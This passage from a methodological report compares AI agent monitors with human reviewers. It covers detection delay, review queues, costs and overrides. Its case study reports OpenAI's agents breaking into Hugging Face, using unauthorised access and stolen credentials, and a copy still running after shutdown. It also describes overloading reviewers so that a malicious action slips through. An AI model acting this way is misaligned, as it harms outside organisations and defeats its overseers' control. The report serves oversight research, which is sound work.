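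Confidence was no better as a guide, since participants rated theirs 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. They spent longer on the tasks where they dealt with the defect (10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8), but some of that time may have gone into the repair. The study concerned code review, so its success rate is weak evidence about permission prompts. But a log of prompts opened and answered has the same weakness, because it records that someone responded, not whether they understood the command.

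The study also supports delaying the debriefing. Halfway through, participants saw the results for their first three solutions, and the share of hidden defects they corrected then rose from 28% to 51%. One said the results had made them suspect a trap, though practice may explain some of the rise. There were signs that a visible failure sharpened people's attention only briefly. Participants corrected 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of code came in between. This contrast is tentative because only six people contributed to the second figure. If it holds, experimenters who tell reviewers immediately when they catch a planted case should leave plenty of ordinary work before the next one.

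Better displays may make review faster without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a redesigned view of an agent's actions with 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the old view, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. If it had measured only review time, the new view would have looked like a clear success.

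## Measuring how soon problems are found

A monitor and a human reviewer may catch the same harmful actions, but one may catch them a day later, for example after a stranger has already used a leaked password. When experimenters plant the cases, they know when each one appeared and so when the delay began. For real harm, they have to work out the start from logs. In both cases, they also have to decide what counts as the end of the delay.

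### Five times to record

Detection delay can be measured from a harmful action until the monitor or reviewer flags it, until a person reads the flag, or until someone stops the action. These end points can be hours apart, as in the OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe.

Experimenters should record five times for each harmful case: when the agent acted, when there was first enough evidence to recognise the harm, when the monitor or reviewer flagged it, when a person read the flag, and when someone stopped or reversed the action.

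Measuring to when a problem is noticed, rather than to when it is fixed, can change which method ranks as faster. Suppose an agent publishes a file containing a password at 10:20 and its session ends at 11:00. The monitor flags the session at 11:10, but a safety reviewer doesn't open the flag until 13:10 and replaces the password at 13:20. In a matching session without the monitor, the user notices the password at 11:40 and replaces it at 11:45. With the monitor, the problem was noticed 30 minutes sooner but fixed 95 minutes later.

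If the monitor and the human reviewer judge the same case, the choice of starting point can't change which is faster, because it adds the same amount to both delays. It can change the ranking in a randomised comparison, where they judge different sessions. Suppose that sessions last three hours in the monitor's arm and 30 minutes in the reviewer's, and that the harm typically occurs halfway through. The monitor flags it 10 minutes after the session ends, and the reviewer 40 minutes after. The monitor is then faster when delay is measured from the end of the session, but slower when it is measured from the harmful action, at 100 minutes against the reviewer's 55. This could easily happen with coding agents, since users leave auto mode running for hours.

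Harm may become recognisable only after the action. For example, an agent might send data to an address that looks like the company's own, and only a later message shows that it belongs to someone else. The time from the action to the flag measures how long the organisation was exposed, but the time from the later message to the flag is a fairer measure of the reviewer. Labellers should decide once for each case when the harm became recognisable, using the full record and without knowing who flagged it. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning may have evidence earlier than a person who sees only the commands, and the results should reflect that advantage.

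### Waiting for a verdict

Synchronous review holds an action until the review is finished, so the main measures are how long the agent waits and what share of harmful actions the review stops before they take effect. The denominator for that share should be all harmful actions the agent attempted, including those that never reached a reviewer.

Experimenters should measure waiting time on harmless actions too, because they cause nearly all of the delay. The median and the 95th percentile (the wait that 95% of actions don't exceed) describe waiting time better than the mean. If a user answers 90 of 100 prompts in five seconds and the other 10 after a half-hour break, the median is five seconds and the 95th percentile is 30 minutes. The mean is about three minutes, even though none of the prompts waited close to that long.

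The median and the 95th percentile both matter for monitors as well. In Anthropic's tests on stored data, the monitor's quick pass sent 8.5% of harmless actions on to the slower pass. Because that is more than 5%, the slower pass would affect the 95th percentile but not the median.

### Harm that nobody finds

Average delay is the natural measure to report for asynchronous review, but experimenters can calculate it only for the harmful actions that were found. A method that catches 10 of 100 harmful actions, each after one minute, therefore has a shorter average delay than a method that catches 90, each after ten minutes.

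| | Catches 10 | Catches 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay among caught harms | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Share of all harms caught within 5 minutes | 10% | 0% |
| Share of all harms caught within 30 minutes | 10% | 90% |
| Average time undetected during the first hour | 54 minutes | 15 minutes |

The method that misses 90% of the harm looks ten times as fast when the two are compared by average delay. The average can even get worse when a method improves. If the method that catches 10 also caught another 40, each after 20 minutes, its average delay would rise from one minute to about 16, even though it would catch nothing later than before.

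Reporting the share of all harms caught within fixed time limits avoids this problem. Experimenters should choose these limits before the trial, based on how quickly the damage grows. If a leaked password is likely to be misused within five minutes, the method that catches 10 is better, because the other catches none in time. If backups make a deletion reversible for a month, a day's delay may hardly matter.

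The last row of the table shows the average delay across all 100 harms, using the actual delay for each caught harm and the full 60 minutes for each uncaught one. For the method that catches 10, the average is (10 × 1 + 90 × 60) ÷ 100, or about 54 minutes.

Statisticians call an undetected case censored, because they know only that its detection time is longer than the period of observation. That period often differs between cases, since an action on the last day of a trial leaves less time for anyone to find it. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, allows for this. It estimates the share detected by time t as

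D(t) = 1 − Π (1 − dᵢ ÷ nᵢ)

where the product covers every detection time up to t, dᵢ is the number of cases detected at that time, and nᵢ is the number still undetected and under observation just before it.

Suppose an arm contains 100 harmful outputs and the monitor flags 40 of them within an hour. For 20 of the other 60, the trial ends at that point. Of the 40 still under observation, the monitor flags 10 by the end of the first day. The share still undetected after a day is 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45, so the estimated share detected is 55%. Counting the 20 as misses would give 50%. Dropping them would raise the estimate to 62.5%, because the monitor hadn't yet found any of them.

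The method is valid only if observation stops for reasons unrelated to how soon a flag would have come. This is usually true when observation stops because the trial is over, but not when a user shuts down a session because something looks wrong.

Plotting D(t) for both arms on the same axes shows when each arm finds harm and how much it eventually finds. The final height of each curve is the arm's sensitivity over the full period, so it depends on the audit of unflagged outputs. In the earlier audit example, the monitor flagged 200 harmful outputs and missed an estimated 198. If it flagged 160 of the 200 within half an hour, a developer who ignored the misses would report that it found 80% of harm in that time. Counting the estimated misses, the share would be 160 ÷ 398, or about 40%.

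The two curves may also cross, as they would for the methods in the table, and calling one arm "faster" is then wrong for part of the period. The curves will be imprecise if there are few harmful cases. For example, if an arm contains 20 harms and the monitor finds 10 of them within 30 minutes, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 27% to 73%.

### Flags waiting for a reader

A flag often has to wait until a safety reviewer has dealt with earlier ones. In the simplest model of such a queue, one reviewer takes cases in order, cases arrive at random, and reading times vary randomly around an average. The mean time from a flag's arrival to the end of its review is then

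1 ÷ (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of cases the reviewer can handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive per hour.

A reviewer who can handle 12 cases an hour spends an average of five minutes on each. If 10 cases arrive per hour, each takes a mean of 1 ÷ (12 − 10) hours, or 30 minutes, including 25 minutes of waiting. If 11.5 arrive, the mean is 1 ÷ (12 − 11.5) hours, or two hours, so a 15% increase in flags makes it four times as long. In this model, one case in twenty takes more than about three times the mean, which is 90 minutes at the lower rate and six hours at the higher one. If 12 or more arrive per hour, the backlog keeps growing.

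A more sensitive monitor can therefore delay human review of every flag, including those the old monitor would also have raised. Suppose the old monitor flags an average of 10 outputs an hour, 2 of them harmful, and the new one flags 11.5, 2.1 of them harmful. The reviewer finishes about 86% of the old monitor's flags within an hour of their arrival, but only 39% of the new one's. Although the new monitor catches more harmful outputs, the number reviewed within an hour of being flagged falls from about 1.7 to 0.8 per hour of operation.

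If a second reviewer shares the queue of 11.5 flags an hour, the mean time falls from two hours to about six and a half minutes. Reading the most severe flags first also helps, though it depends on the monitor's severity ratings and makes the remaining flags wait longer.

Real waits are usually longer than the formula predicts because flags arrive in bursts and reviewers do not work around the clock. For example, one faulty update can make hundreds of agents misbehave at once. At Anthropic, people read only a tiny fraction of the flagged transcripts, so most flags are not in a queue. The median time to human reading is undefined there because people never read most of the flags.

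Queues also affect the design of the experiment. If both arms send flags to the same safety reviewers, a monitor that raises many false alarms also slows the other arm, so each arm needs its own reviewers. Planted cases also take reviewers' time. Adding one every two hours to a queue of 10 real flags an hour would raise the mean time from 30 minutes to 40. In shadow running, the monitor's flags don't normally enter the queue, so the experimenters learn when it would have flagged a case but not when a person would have read it.

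### OpenAI's 30 minutes

OpenAI's monitor checks an internal coding session within 30 minutes after the session ends, according to IT Brief UK. If an agent did something harmful ten minutes into a six-hour session, the monitor might therefore not flag it for another six hours and 20 minutes.

The figure also covers only the time up to the monitor's verdict, not the time a person takes to read the alert or act on it. The roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months amount to fewer than seven a day, so a long queue seems unlikely unless they came in bursts. Reviewers could still take a long time to decide what to do about an alert, even with a short queue.

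OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces concerning activity, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published in August. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Together, these goals allow about an hour from flag to pause. Both are targets, and neither covers the time from the harmful action to the flag. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

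### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face, and when

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents shows how much these definitions matter. The main events, mostly from OpenAI's technical report, are as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network; staff trace it to a test but advise that the test need not stop |
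| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and shuts down a compromised service; tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the last day |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
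| 19 July | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems, and staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack on Hugging Face |

Hugging Face's delay depends on what counts as the start of the attack. The agents first ran a command on one of its servers at 16:07 UTC on 11 July, about 46 hours before the last recorded action. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which begins at 02:28 on 9 July, when the agents were still on other companies' systems, preparing the attack. Counted from then, the campaign lasted four and a half days.

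Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts security signals with first revealing the attack, but does not say when. Staff may have responded within minutes of the system's flag or a day later. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but nothing had combined them or raised their priority. An experiment should therefore specify whether to measure detection time up to the first signal or the first alert that reaches a person.

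An earlier response would have mattered a great deal. Daily counts from noze imply that 72% of the roughly 17,600 recovered actions came after 10 July, 29% after 11 July and only 6% on the final day. The number of actions is a crude measure of harm, but the agents had done most of what they were going to do by the time Hugging Face cut them off. The defenders may not have caused the drop after 11 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an inquiry by the evaluation organisation METR, found that many of the agents' runs had ended together around the start of 12 July, but could not establish why.

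OpenAI took about nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own agents. The alert of 19 July concerned an intrusion into OpenAI's systems, and staff did not at first see a link with Hugging Face. They found the link the next day through human investigation and a conversation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. If an experiment counted the alert of 19 July as detection of the attack on Hugging Face, the delay would be just under eight days. If it required a flag on that attack itself, OpenAI's monitoring would have no detection time, and the case would be censored.

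The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets. Under the new goals, an alert that triggered a page should have led to a pause by about 13:03. The stopping time is also imprecise, because OpenAI had shut down all known workloads of the main model's family by 23 July but found another copy running on 29 July.

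It is harder to decide when OpenAI could first have recognised the danger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats earlier events as warnings, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. To reduce hindsight bias, labellers can read the logs in order, without knowing the outcome, and mark where they would have paused the tests. They should do this separately for each kind of evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. A monitor reading that reasoning could have noticed this much sooner than someone watching network traffic.

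Precise measurement also requires precise logs. The transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues had approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Their analysis supports the date on which Hugging Face cut off the agents, but their remit did not cover OpenAI's detection and response, so the account of who noticed what inside OpenAI is the company's own. Dates can also differ between accounts. Willison, working from a conference talk by OpenAI, lists the company's first contact with Hugging Face under 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report does.

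The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, and most of the break-in at Hugging Face also happened on a weekend. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day. A trial that ran only during office hours would miss the delays that matter most in a case like this.

OpenAI states that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Replaying old activity can support a claim about when the monitor would have raised a flag, but it can't show how people would have responded. When the staff on call investigated an alert on 27 June, they let the test continue.

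## Measuring cost and reviewer workload

A monitor that misses slightly more harm than people do may still be the better choice if it is much cheaper. But running the model or paying the reviewers is only part of what an arm costs, because false blocks waste work and missed harms do damage. The full cost of an arm is

C = K + wT + cF + LM + S + A + P

and experimenters have to find each term in a different place.

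| Cost | Where the figure comes from | Who usually bears it |
|---|---|---|
| K: monitor computation | Usage logs, multiplied by the price of the model | The developer or its customer, depending on the plan |
| wT: reviewer time | Hours (T) from a timed sample; hourly cost (w) from pay and overheads | The employer of the user or safety reviewer |
| cF: false blocks | Number (F) from reference labels; average cost (c) from retries and lost time in the logs | The user and the user's employer |
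| LM: misses | Number (M) from audits or planted cases; average loss (L) from past incidents | The organisation, and outsiders whose data or systems suffer |
| S: set-up | Hours spent writing rules and training reviewers, spread over the actions they will cover | The organisation's administrators |
| A: audits | Labellers' hours | The organisation or the developer |
| P: appeals | The user's time, plus the cost of a second review | Mostly the user |

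The last column matters because whoever chooses the reviewer may not bear the cost of its mistakes. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, much of the damage fell on a company that had no say in how OpenAI monitored its tests. An organisation that counts only its own losses will tend to spend too little on review. Experimenters should therefore add up the costs to everyone before working out who pays them. They should count each cost only once. For example, a retry after a false block uses more computation, which should be counted in either K or cF, but not both.

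### Break-even on 10,000 actions

The monitor in the first example of base rates checked 10,000 actions, missed 2 of the 20 harmful ones and wrongly blocked about 100 harmless ones. Suppose that it costs $100 to run and that each false block costs $5. Human reviewers would cost $10,000, which is a minute per action at $60 an hour. They would make 20 false blocks and miss 1 harmful action. Leaving out set-up, audits and appeals for now, the two arms cost

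monitor: $100 + 100 × $5 + 2L = $600 + 2L

people: $10,000 + 20 × $5 + L = $10,100 + L.

Human review pays only if a missed harm costs more than $9,500. To use this result, an organisation only has to judge whether a typical miss would cost more than that, so it doesn't need an exact value for L.

In general, the break-even loss is

L* = D ÷ [N × p × (m₁ − m₂)]

where D is the extra cost of human review before counting misses ($9,500 here), N is the number of actions, p is the base rate, and m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates of the monitor and the people. In the example, the monitor misses 10% and people miss 5%. The next table varies the base rate and the human miss rate and keeps everything else the same.

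| Human miss rate | 2 harmful actions in 10,000 | 20 in 10,000 | 200 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $47,500 | $4,750 | about $475 |
| 5% | $95,000 | $9,500 | about $950 |
| 8% | $237,500 | $23,750 | about $2,375 |
| 10% or more | never pays | never pays | never pays |

When harmful actions are ten times rarer, each extra one caught costs ten times as much. The human miss rate matters even more, because if reviewers miss as large a share of harmful actions as the monitor does, paying for human review gains nothing at any value of L. At the miss rate of Anthropic's 1,053 testers, reviewers would miss about 17 of the 20 harmful actions.

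An experimenter could not rely on the $9,500 figure if these rates had been measured on this batch alone. With one miss in 20, the true human miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, and with two misses in 20, the monitor's could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. These ranges are wide enough that either the human reviewers or the monitor could have a large advantage.

The $10,000 figure also assumes that people read every action. If only 720 of the 10,000 reached a reviewer, as in OpenAI's snapshot, human review would cost $720 at the same rate and the monitor would cost about $7. If the errors stayed the same, human review would be worth the extra money if a missed harm cost more than about $313.

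Small changes in these assumptions can also change which monitor is best. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) tests language models that moderate online content and pass doubtful items to human reviewers. On one of its two datasets, GPT-4o-mini had the highest expected cost of nine models when a human review cost 0.4 times as much as a mistake, but the lowest when a review cost 0.64 times as much. A comparison should therefore report results for a range of assumed costs.

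### Why an average loss can mislead

Suppose that 99 of every 100 missed harms cost $100 and the other costs $1 million. The average is $10,099, so human review would be barely worth its cost in the example. But if a trial has only three misses, there is a 97% chance that all three cost $100. In that case, its organisers would estimate the average loss at $100 and conclude that the monitor was far cheaper. They would need 299 misses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one $1 million miss, which would take about 1.5 million actions at the monitor's rate of 2 misses per 10,000.

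Even a correct average doesn't show how severe the worst losses could be. A company that could absorb a hundred losses of $10,000 might not survive one of $1 million. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the company Scale AI for deciding whether an AI agent is fit for deployment, includes an optional limit on severe losses. One suggested measure is conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. It would be $1 million per miss in this example, but only $10,099 if every miss cost the same.

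Experimenters can also replace LM with a separate term for each level of severity:

L₁M₁ + L₂M₂ + L₃M₃ + …

This shows whether the monitor and the people miss different kinds of harm. A monitor that misses two deleted scratch files has done better than a person who misses one deleted customer database, although it has twice as many misses. For the most severe level, evaluators have to estimate the loss by judging what could happen, because a trial will rarely contain a case. Near misses can help with that estimate. In one incident that Anthropic describes, auto mode stopped an agent whose queued deletions would have torn down AI training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

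Organisations can then calculate a break-even point for each kind of work. According to Anthropic, Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, does this informally by weighing the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be. He uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each command himself when a session involves production infrastructure.

False blocks also vary in cost. Anthropic notes that most false blocks in auto mode lead only to a retry. But if an agent starts work at 10 p.m. and a false block at 11 p.m. leaves it waiting for an answer, the user loses a night's output. If 97 false blocks cost five cents each and 3 cost $165 each, the average is about $5, as in the example, and the three account for nearly all of the total.

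### Pricing the monitor

Usage logs give the most reliable figure in the formula. A customer's bill is less reliable because it can leave out the monitor's computation, which someone always pays for. Since August 2026, Anthropic has not charged Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for this computation. On Enterprise plans and accounts that pay by usage, the monitor's calls count towards the customer's usage, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. But if Anthropic's server checks the actions as part of the session's ordinary requests, there are no separate calls to count.

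Because auto mode's slower second pass runs only on flagged actions, the average cost per action is

quick pass + (share flagged × slow pass).

If the slow pass cost ten times as much as the quick one and ran only on the 8.5% of actions that the quick pass flagged, the average cost per action would be 1.85 times that of a quick pass, compared with 10 times if the slow pass alone ran on every action.

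Customers may still find a monitor's usage surprisingly high. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, one user reports that Auto-review accounted for more of their 12,092 turns in a month than the models they had selected. This is a single unverified report, and turns don't measure cost, but it is a good reason to log the monitor's computation separately from the agent's.

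Checks by a model are usually far cheaper than checks by people. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, each label cost $0.083 from paid workers and about $0.001 from GPT-5.2. The workers earned about £9 an hour, so the gap would be wider with software developers, who are paid more. Neither figure includes the cost of designing the task, which was similar for both because the researchers gave the model the guidelines they had written for people.

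### Pricing people's time and effort

Experimenters can calculate the cost of dedicated reviewers by multiplying review time by an hourly rate, as *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) does in comparing models and people who check whether videos are suitable for advertisers. A user in the middle of a task also needs time to get back to it after each prompt, so the time between opening a prompt and answering it understates the total time lost. It can also overstate the time lost if the user steps away before answering. Experimenters can watch a sample of sessions to correct for both errors. They should then multiply the number of prompts by the mean time per prompt, not the median, to get the total.

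The time a review stays open is a particularly bad measure of reviewer workload. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests (proposed code changes) written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their reviews took 3.5 times as long to complete, but they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. The paper attributes this to requests spending longer in a queue and reviewers spending less time inspecting them. An experimenter who counted the whole interval as reviewer time would conclude that human review had become much more expensive, when reviewers were probably putting less work into it.

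Hours also don't measure how tiring the work is. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both. The most demanding activity was understanding and reviewing code they had not written. Developers who found it more demanding to watch agents while doing other work were more likely to say agents had made their job less satisfying. The correlation was moderate (0.34), and the survey cannot show which caused which.

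Mental effort has no obvious price, so experimenters should report it alongside the dollar cost instead of adding it to the total. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) reports processing time and mental demand separately in a comparison of three ways of presenting code for review. The automated part of the process took between 114 and 157 seconds, while people rated the mental demand at 47 or 48 out of 100 in all three. An organisation that looked only at the software's speed might have expected the fastest version to be less demanding for its reviewers.

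### Set-up, audits and appeals

Both automated monitoring and manual approval need preparation. For Auto-review, OpenAI advises customers who want their own policy to copy the whole default text and then adapt it to their risks. For manual approval, staff at Garner Health maintained lists of approved commands by hand before auto mode. The number of actions that share a set-up cost greatly affects the cost comparison. If an organisation spends $20,000 setting up its monitor and uses it for a million actions, that adds $200 per 10,000 actions and lowers the break-even loss from $9,500 to $9,300. With only 20,000 actions, set-up adds $10,000 per 10,000 actions, and human review is cheaper even before counting any misses.

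OpenAI also advises customers to widen the sandbox slightly for safe, common tasks so that fewer actions need review. This would also leave human reviewers with fewer actions to approve. If experimenters adjust the sandbox only in the monitor's arm, they will credit the monitor with a reduction in workload that the human reviewers could also have had.

Audits can cost more than the monitor. In the earlier audit of four groups, labellers checked 2,724 of 100,000 outputs. At five minutes each and $60 an hour, reading each output once would cost $13,620, or about $1,360 per 10,000 outputs. That is more than twice the monitor's $600 cost before misses. The cost of an audit should be charged to the monitor's arm if the organisation will need the audit for as long as it uses the monitor, and to the trial's budget if the audit only serves the trial. If human reviewers could work without such an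 ongoing audit, the break-even loss would fall to about $8,140.

An appeal takes the user's time and requires another check. In Codex, a user can pick a recent denial and approve that exact action for one retry, but the retry goes back through Auto-review, which can deny it again. If users appealed 20 of the 100 false blocks and spent two minutes on each, their time would cost only $40. If an appeal releases a harmful action, the damage should be counted with the misses.

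### OpenAI's Auto-review figures

OpenAI's April 2026 report on Auto-review focuses mostly on how much the monitor reduces the need for human approval. According to Trębacz and colleagues, sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than in manual mode. In their illustrative example of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode. Auto-review denied 7, after which only 3 interrupted the user, 240 times fewer than in manual mode.

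How much money this saves depends on what each interruption costs. Avoiding 717 prompts saves about an hour if each takes five seconds and about 12 hours if each takes a minute. Anthropic reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The two companies' figures can't be used to rank their products, because one counts interruptions and the other measures the time between them, and each company used its own manual mode as the baseline.

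Trębacz and colleagues also report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the sandbox. This rate measures friction, meaning how often the monitor blocks requests. It doesn't measure accuracy, and a monitor that approved everything would score 100%. Suppose that 5 of the 720 requests were harmful. A monitor that denied those 5 and 2 harmless ones would have an approval rate of 99.0%, and so would a monitor that denied 7 harmless requests and approved all 5 harmful ones.

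The figure is even less informative about safety because Trębacz and colleagues compared Auto-review with users on requests from March 2026 that the users had approved. The 0.9% that Auto-review denied may therefore include harmful actions that users wrongly approved, as well as harmless ones that Auto-review wrongly denied.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of live requests, but its 90.3% denial rate for overreach comes from synthetic cases that OpenAI constructed. Whether that rate holds in live use depends on how closely real overreach resembles those cases. Dividing the 7 denials by 0.903 also does not show that the snapshot contained about 8 harmful requests, because some or all of the 7 may have been harmless.

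The result depends heavily on which synthetic cases are used. On attacks that plant hostile instructions in material the agent reads, Auto-review denied 99.3% of cases in three categories, such as leaking secrets. Adding other categories, including destructive deletions, lowered this to 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the extra misses not serious enough to block. In another test it scored 96.1%, but it needed to reject only one action in a whole run to succeed.

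None of these rates covers harm inside the sandbox, which Auto-review never checks. If 100 harmful actions occurred and 40 stayed inside the sandbox, a monitor that stopped 90.3% of the rest would stop about 54 of the 100. OpenAI's figures therefore give a good idea of how many prompts people would no longer have to answer, but they don't provide F or M for the cost formula.

### Do auto mode users produce more?

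A full comparison might also subtract from each arm's cost the value of any extra work the arm makes possible. Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests, which it attributes to fewer interruptions. This explanation is plausible because agents can keep working overnight. But Anthropic does not describe a comparison group or any adjustment for differences between users, so the figure shows only an association.

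Developers who submit many changes have the most prompts to avoid, so they may be the first to switch to auto mode. Suppose that some developers submit 10 pull requests a week and others 6, whichever mode they use. If 75% of auto mode users and 30% of manual users submit 10, the averages are 9 and 7.2, a difference of exactly 25% even though auto mode has no effect. Assigning the default at random, as proposed earlier for 14 August, would have distinguished an effect of auto mode from a difference in who chooses it.

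More pull requests also mean more work for reviewers. A team that reviews 100 a week, at half an hour each, would need another 12.5 hours a week to review 25% more. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers already agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents write. Experimenters should count this extra review time against the arm that produces it, and should count a change as a benefit only if the team eventually accepts it.

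### How much to send to people

Many organisations want a monitor to handle most cases and pass the rest to people. The overall share of cases handled correctly is then

reliability = s × a + (1 − s) × h

where s is the share that the automated system handles alone, a is its success rate on those cases, and h is people's success rate on the others. Chatrath and colleagues applied this to AI agents that answered questions about patients' records and stated how confident they were. Clinicians would review the answers with low confidence. Two models were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To raise overall reliability to 76%, however, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other only 29.6%, presumably because its confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. At $5 per review, the difference would come to $4,800 per 10,000 cases.

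The result depends on how well people handle the cases they receive. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the lowest human success rate at which an arrangement would reach its target. For example, if a system handles 70% of cases alone and gets 75% of those right, people must get at least about 78% of the rest right to reach 76% overall.

That success rate may fall as people receive more cases. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose attention is limited. The chance that the reviewer correctly judges the nth case is

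r(n) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − k)]

where k is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 cases and then gets two percentage points worse with each one. Reliability is 60% at the 45th case, reaches 20% at the 65th, and stays there.

In this model, sending more cases to people can let more harm through. Suppose an agent takes 140 actions, 12 of them harmful, and a monitor flags 40, including 10 of the harmful ones. If the reviewer reads only the flagged actions, in random order, average reliability is 94% and the reviewer catches about 9.4 of the 12 harmful actions. If the reviewer reads all 140, average reliability falls to 45% and the reviewer catches about 5.5. The reviewer might then find the two harmful actions that the monitor missed, but would overlook far more of the other ten.

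Turan ran the model on 125 actions, and a language model rated the risk of the less clear-cut ones. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send to the reviewer | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the reviewer reads everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

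An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the system sends 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, then 50 harmless actions are enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. If it sends only 26%, the reviewer stays reliable until there are about 100 harmless actions.

Turan says that this result comes from a model, not a study of people. Excessive review does harm in the model because reviewers are assumed to tire in this way. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, that reviewers never recover with rest, and that they are as likely to miss an obvious danger as a subtle one. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 test actions as needing approval or blocking. Far fewer actions are harmful in live use, so the percentages are not a guide to performance there.

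There is some evidence that real reviewers get worse as they review more. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, detection fell after many prompts. In *Habituation at the Gate*, the approval rate for agents' pull requests rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience, while the rate for human-written ones in the same projects fell. But some reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' work was usually sound, and the study did not measure how many defects they missed.

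If reliability does fall with workload, experimenters can't measure a human miss rate on a few cases and apply it to thousands. The break-even example uses a human miss rate of 5% for 10,000 actions. At a minute per action, one person would need about four weeks of full-time work to review them all. Such a workload is plausible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems, 68% of which took at most ten steps before a person intervened. With an intervention at least every ten steps, 10,000 steps would mean at least 1,000 interventions.

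Turan proposes replacing the assumed curve with one measured in a study of real reviewers. Experimenters could randomly assign reviewers to receive, say, 20, 60 or 200 cases a day, with the same planted cases at random positions among them. The results would show how many cases a person can read a day before adding another makes them miss more harm than it helps them catch.

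## Measuring the effect of human overrides

In many organisations, a monitor first blocks or passes an action, and people can then override it by releasing a blocked action or stopping one that it passed. OpenAI's staff did something similar to releasing a blocked action when they let a test continue after the security alert of 27 June 2026.

Experimenters should count releases and stops separately because they carry opposite risks. A release either corrects a false block or lets harm through, so releases can lower the false positive rate but never raise sensitivity. Stops can raise sensitivity, but each mistaken stop adds a false block.

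People can override only what they see. Claude Code asks the user about denials only after several have occurred. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, 3 denials ended with a question to the user, so at that rate a study of 300 such questions would need about a million actions. Stops are even harder to study in auto mode because users may never see the actions that it passes, so an absence of stops may only mean that nobody was looking.

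Experimenters should also check whether an override took effect, because Auto-review can deny a Codex action again after the user has approved it. The log should record both the user's approval and whether the action ran.

### What an override rate leaves out

A low override rate can mean that the monitor is accurate or that people aren't paying attention. For releases,

release rate = p × h + (1 − p) × g

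where p is the monitor's precision, h is the share of harmful blocked actions that people release, and g is the share of harmless blocked actions that they release. Many combinations of these three numbers give the same rate. For example, a release rate of 5% could come from a monitor with 95% precision and a perfect reviewer, who releases every harmless action and no harmful ones. It could also come from a monitor with 15% precision and a reviewer who releases 5% of blocked actions at random.

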